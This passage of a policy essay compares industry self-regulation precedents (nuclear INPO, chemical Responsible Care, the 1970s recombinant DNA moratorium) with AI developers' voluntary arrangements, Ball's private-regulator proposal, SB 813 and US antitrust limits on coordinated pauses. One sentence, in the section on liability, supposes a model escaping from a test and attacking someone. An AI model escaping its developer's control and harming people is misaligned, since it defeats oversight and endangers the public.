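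The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. Using a second method, they estimated only 0.66 per 100 plants. These results may be compatible with the findings on pollution. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and stops production, so managers have good reason to take advice on preventing one, whereas pollution mostly harms other people. If this explanation is right, shared advice works well where a company already wants to be careful, as at INPO, and poorly where care mainly benefits outsiders.

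After the study by King and Lenox, the association changed the programme's leadership, brought in outside checks and set up a system for disciplining members. King later wrote, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that these changes seemed to have helped. But outside certification became compulsory in 2005, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), which compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010, found that it had no discernible average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

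The reason may be that the auditors check companies' management systems. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Management System Technical Specification* requires an independent audit of whether a company's system meets the association's standard, but a company can have a good system for setting targets and still set easy ones. Likewise, an auditor might confirm that an AI developer has a procedure for delaying dangerous models, even if the developer has never used it.

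### Geneticists and their grants

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One could have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other inserted DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, but no laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium.

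In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with rules under which riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into binding guidelines for the institutions it funded. Universities had to set up committees to review the work, and the NIH could withdraw money from those that broke the rules.

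The NIH showed that it would punish individual scientists. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried an unapproved gene treatment on two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the only one of the three cases in which competitors clearly agreed to slow down. Scientists wanted to be first with a discovery as much as companies want to be first to market. But the moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, until the Asilomar conference. Scientists also had little to gain by breaking it in secret, since they would have had to publish their results to get credit. A company can profit from a secret experiment by using what it learns in its next product.

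The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria took its experiment to a high-security laboratory in England to satisfy the rules, and failed because its samples were contaminated. Genentech, a private company co-founded by one of the signers of Berg's letter, built the insulin gene from chemicals, which faced looser restrictions. It announced its success that September. Genentech did nothing improper, but working outside the strictest rules gave it an advantage in a lucrative race.

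The geneticists had a funder that could wait, whereas AI developers depend on investors and suppliers who expect growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic alone signed agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large has to keep earning money during a pause, and its funders have little reason to demand one.

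### What AI developers have so far

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The Forum supports safety research and helps its members share methods and information about threats. In September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord has no legal force. NDTV Profit reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

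*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a more ambitious scheme, in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards for developers and audit them every year. Developers that chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over harm other people caused by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

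| Arrangement | Who could stay out | Who inspects | Penalty | Government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No nuclear utility, in practice | INPO staff and people from other utilities | Higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives | The NRC can close a plant |
| Responsible Care before certification | Any company outside the trade association | Nobody from outside the company | Expulsion, never used in the first decade | None in enforcing the programme |
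| Genetic research from 1976 | Companies without federal money | University committees | Loss of grants | The NIH set the rules and paid for much of the research |
| Frontier Model Forum | Any developer | Nobody | None known beyond loss of membership | None |
| White House accord | Any developer | An outside auditor | None in law | Political support only |
| Ball's proposal | Any developer willing to face lawsuits | A licensed private body | Loss of legal protection | A commission licenses the private bodies |

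The Forum looks most like the early Responsible Care programme. It has no known power to make a member delay a model, but it could still do some good, because developers have their own reasons to avoid embarrassing failures and may welcome advice, as chemical companies apparently did about accidents.

The accord reaches further because it includes Google, Meta and xAI, which have no mission body. A board committee at one of these companies might hear about a bad test result that would otherwise have gone no higher than management. Whether the accord helps depends on what the auditor checks and who sees the findings. If each company hires its own auditor and keeps the report private, the accord would not put the same pressure on chief executives as INPO's grades do.

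American finance also offers a discouraging precedent. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it in 2008, after firms such as Bear Stearns had failed to prepare for a fall in house prices. The National Commission cited this case to argue that self-policing should add to government oversight and never replace it.

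Voluntary arrangements can become binding. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that statute made it binding only later.

### Private regulators and SB 813

Ball prefers private bodies because they could pay for scarce expertise and adapt faster than a government agency. INPO, which matches industry salaries, is some evidence for this. He also wants the bodies to compete, so that their rules do not become steadily more complicated and expensive.

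Developers might choose the most lenient body. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, which would remove legal protection from all its clients at once. Careful developers would then have reason to avoid a body with careless clients. But this penalty might be too severe to use. If one private body certified half the industry, the commission would hesitate to expose all those companies to lawsuits because of one client's mistake.

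The reward for joining also limits how much delay a private body could demand. Suppose certification costs a developer $20 million a year and saves it $200 million a year in expected legal claims. The developer would accept delays that cost up to $180 million a year, but would leave rather than accept a two-month delay that cost $1 billion. INPO's members could not leave, because they needed insurance to operate at all.

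Ball would leave developers liable for harm from their own use of a model, for example if the model escaped from a test and attacked someone. Victims of an attack like the one on Hugging Face could still sue. This limit is sensible because a developer has far more control over its own tests than over what its customers do.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would let the state's attorney general designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers, which could then use the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits. Developers' incentive to seek certification depends heavily on the strength of that defence, because without it they would gain little more than a better reputation.

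### Competition law

A company may pause its own work, but rivals that agree to pause together risk breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually find agreements among competitors to restrict output illegal without considering their benefits. The penalties include heavy fines and up to ten years in prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

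Safety is a weak defence for an agreement between competitors under US antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. They argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended a joint pause by saying that competition between them was dangerous would be making much the same argument.

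The government has also objected when rivals set the pace of technology together. In 1969 it sued the large American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled. That agreement harmed the public, whereas a pause in AI might protect it, but a prosecutor could reasonably worry that companies would describe a harmful agreement as a protective one.

Courts treat shared safety standards more leniently and weigh their benefits against the harm to competition. For example, a group of developers might agree not to release any model that helps a beginner break into a hospital's network until its developer has fixed the problem. That rule is much easier to defend than an agreement to release no new models before March, because a developer with a safe model can release it immediately. For the same reason, the rule might not slow the frontier much.

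Alaga and Schuett suggested several versions of this approach in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). In one, a single auditor tests several developers' models, and the developers agree to pause certain work if any model fails. An outside auditor would make the test more credible, but developers who agreed through the auditor to restrict their output would still face the legal risk.

Competition law also makes it harder for an industry body to punish its members. King and Lenox cite this as one reason the chemical association had weak control over its members. INPO largely avoided the problem because an insurer and a regulator could punish its members instead. The Oil & Gas Journal observed that antitrust concerns are more serious for competing oil companies than for regulated utilities, and AI developers are more like the oil companies. AI developers would also worry about revealing secrets to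 one another's inspectors. Ball thinks they need a third party even to share some safety information, because sharing it directly could create antitrust problems.

The lawful ways to coordinate all involve government. Companies may jointly ask Congress to require a slowdown, because competition law generally protects lobbying. The Defense Production Act lets the executive branch approve voluntary agreements that serve national defence, and companies that follow one have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive arrangement could not reasonably achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep a record. A president might be able to use this law for a joint pause, but someone would have to show that the pause served national defence, and Trump has rejected a slowdown.

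A state can also protect private regulators from federal competition law, but only if it supervises them closely. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied this protection to a North Carolina dental board, run mostly by practising dentists, that had tried to drive cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business. A private body designated under a scheme like SB 813's would face a similar objection if developers controlled it and the state rarely reviewed its decisions.

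Congress could instead pass an exemption for AI safety. In his plan for coordination among democracies, Amodei assumes that governments will help where the law is an obstacle. A broad exemption would let the largest developers agree on rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, or sell the same models for longer at higher prices. A narrower one could cover only pauses triggered by a published test, expire after a year or two, and require officials to attend all meetings between the companies. The companies would still be exposed to legal action in Europe, where competition law permits some restrictive agreements that benefit consumers but requires the companies to prove the benefit.
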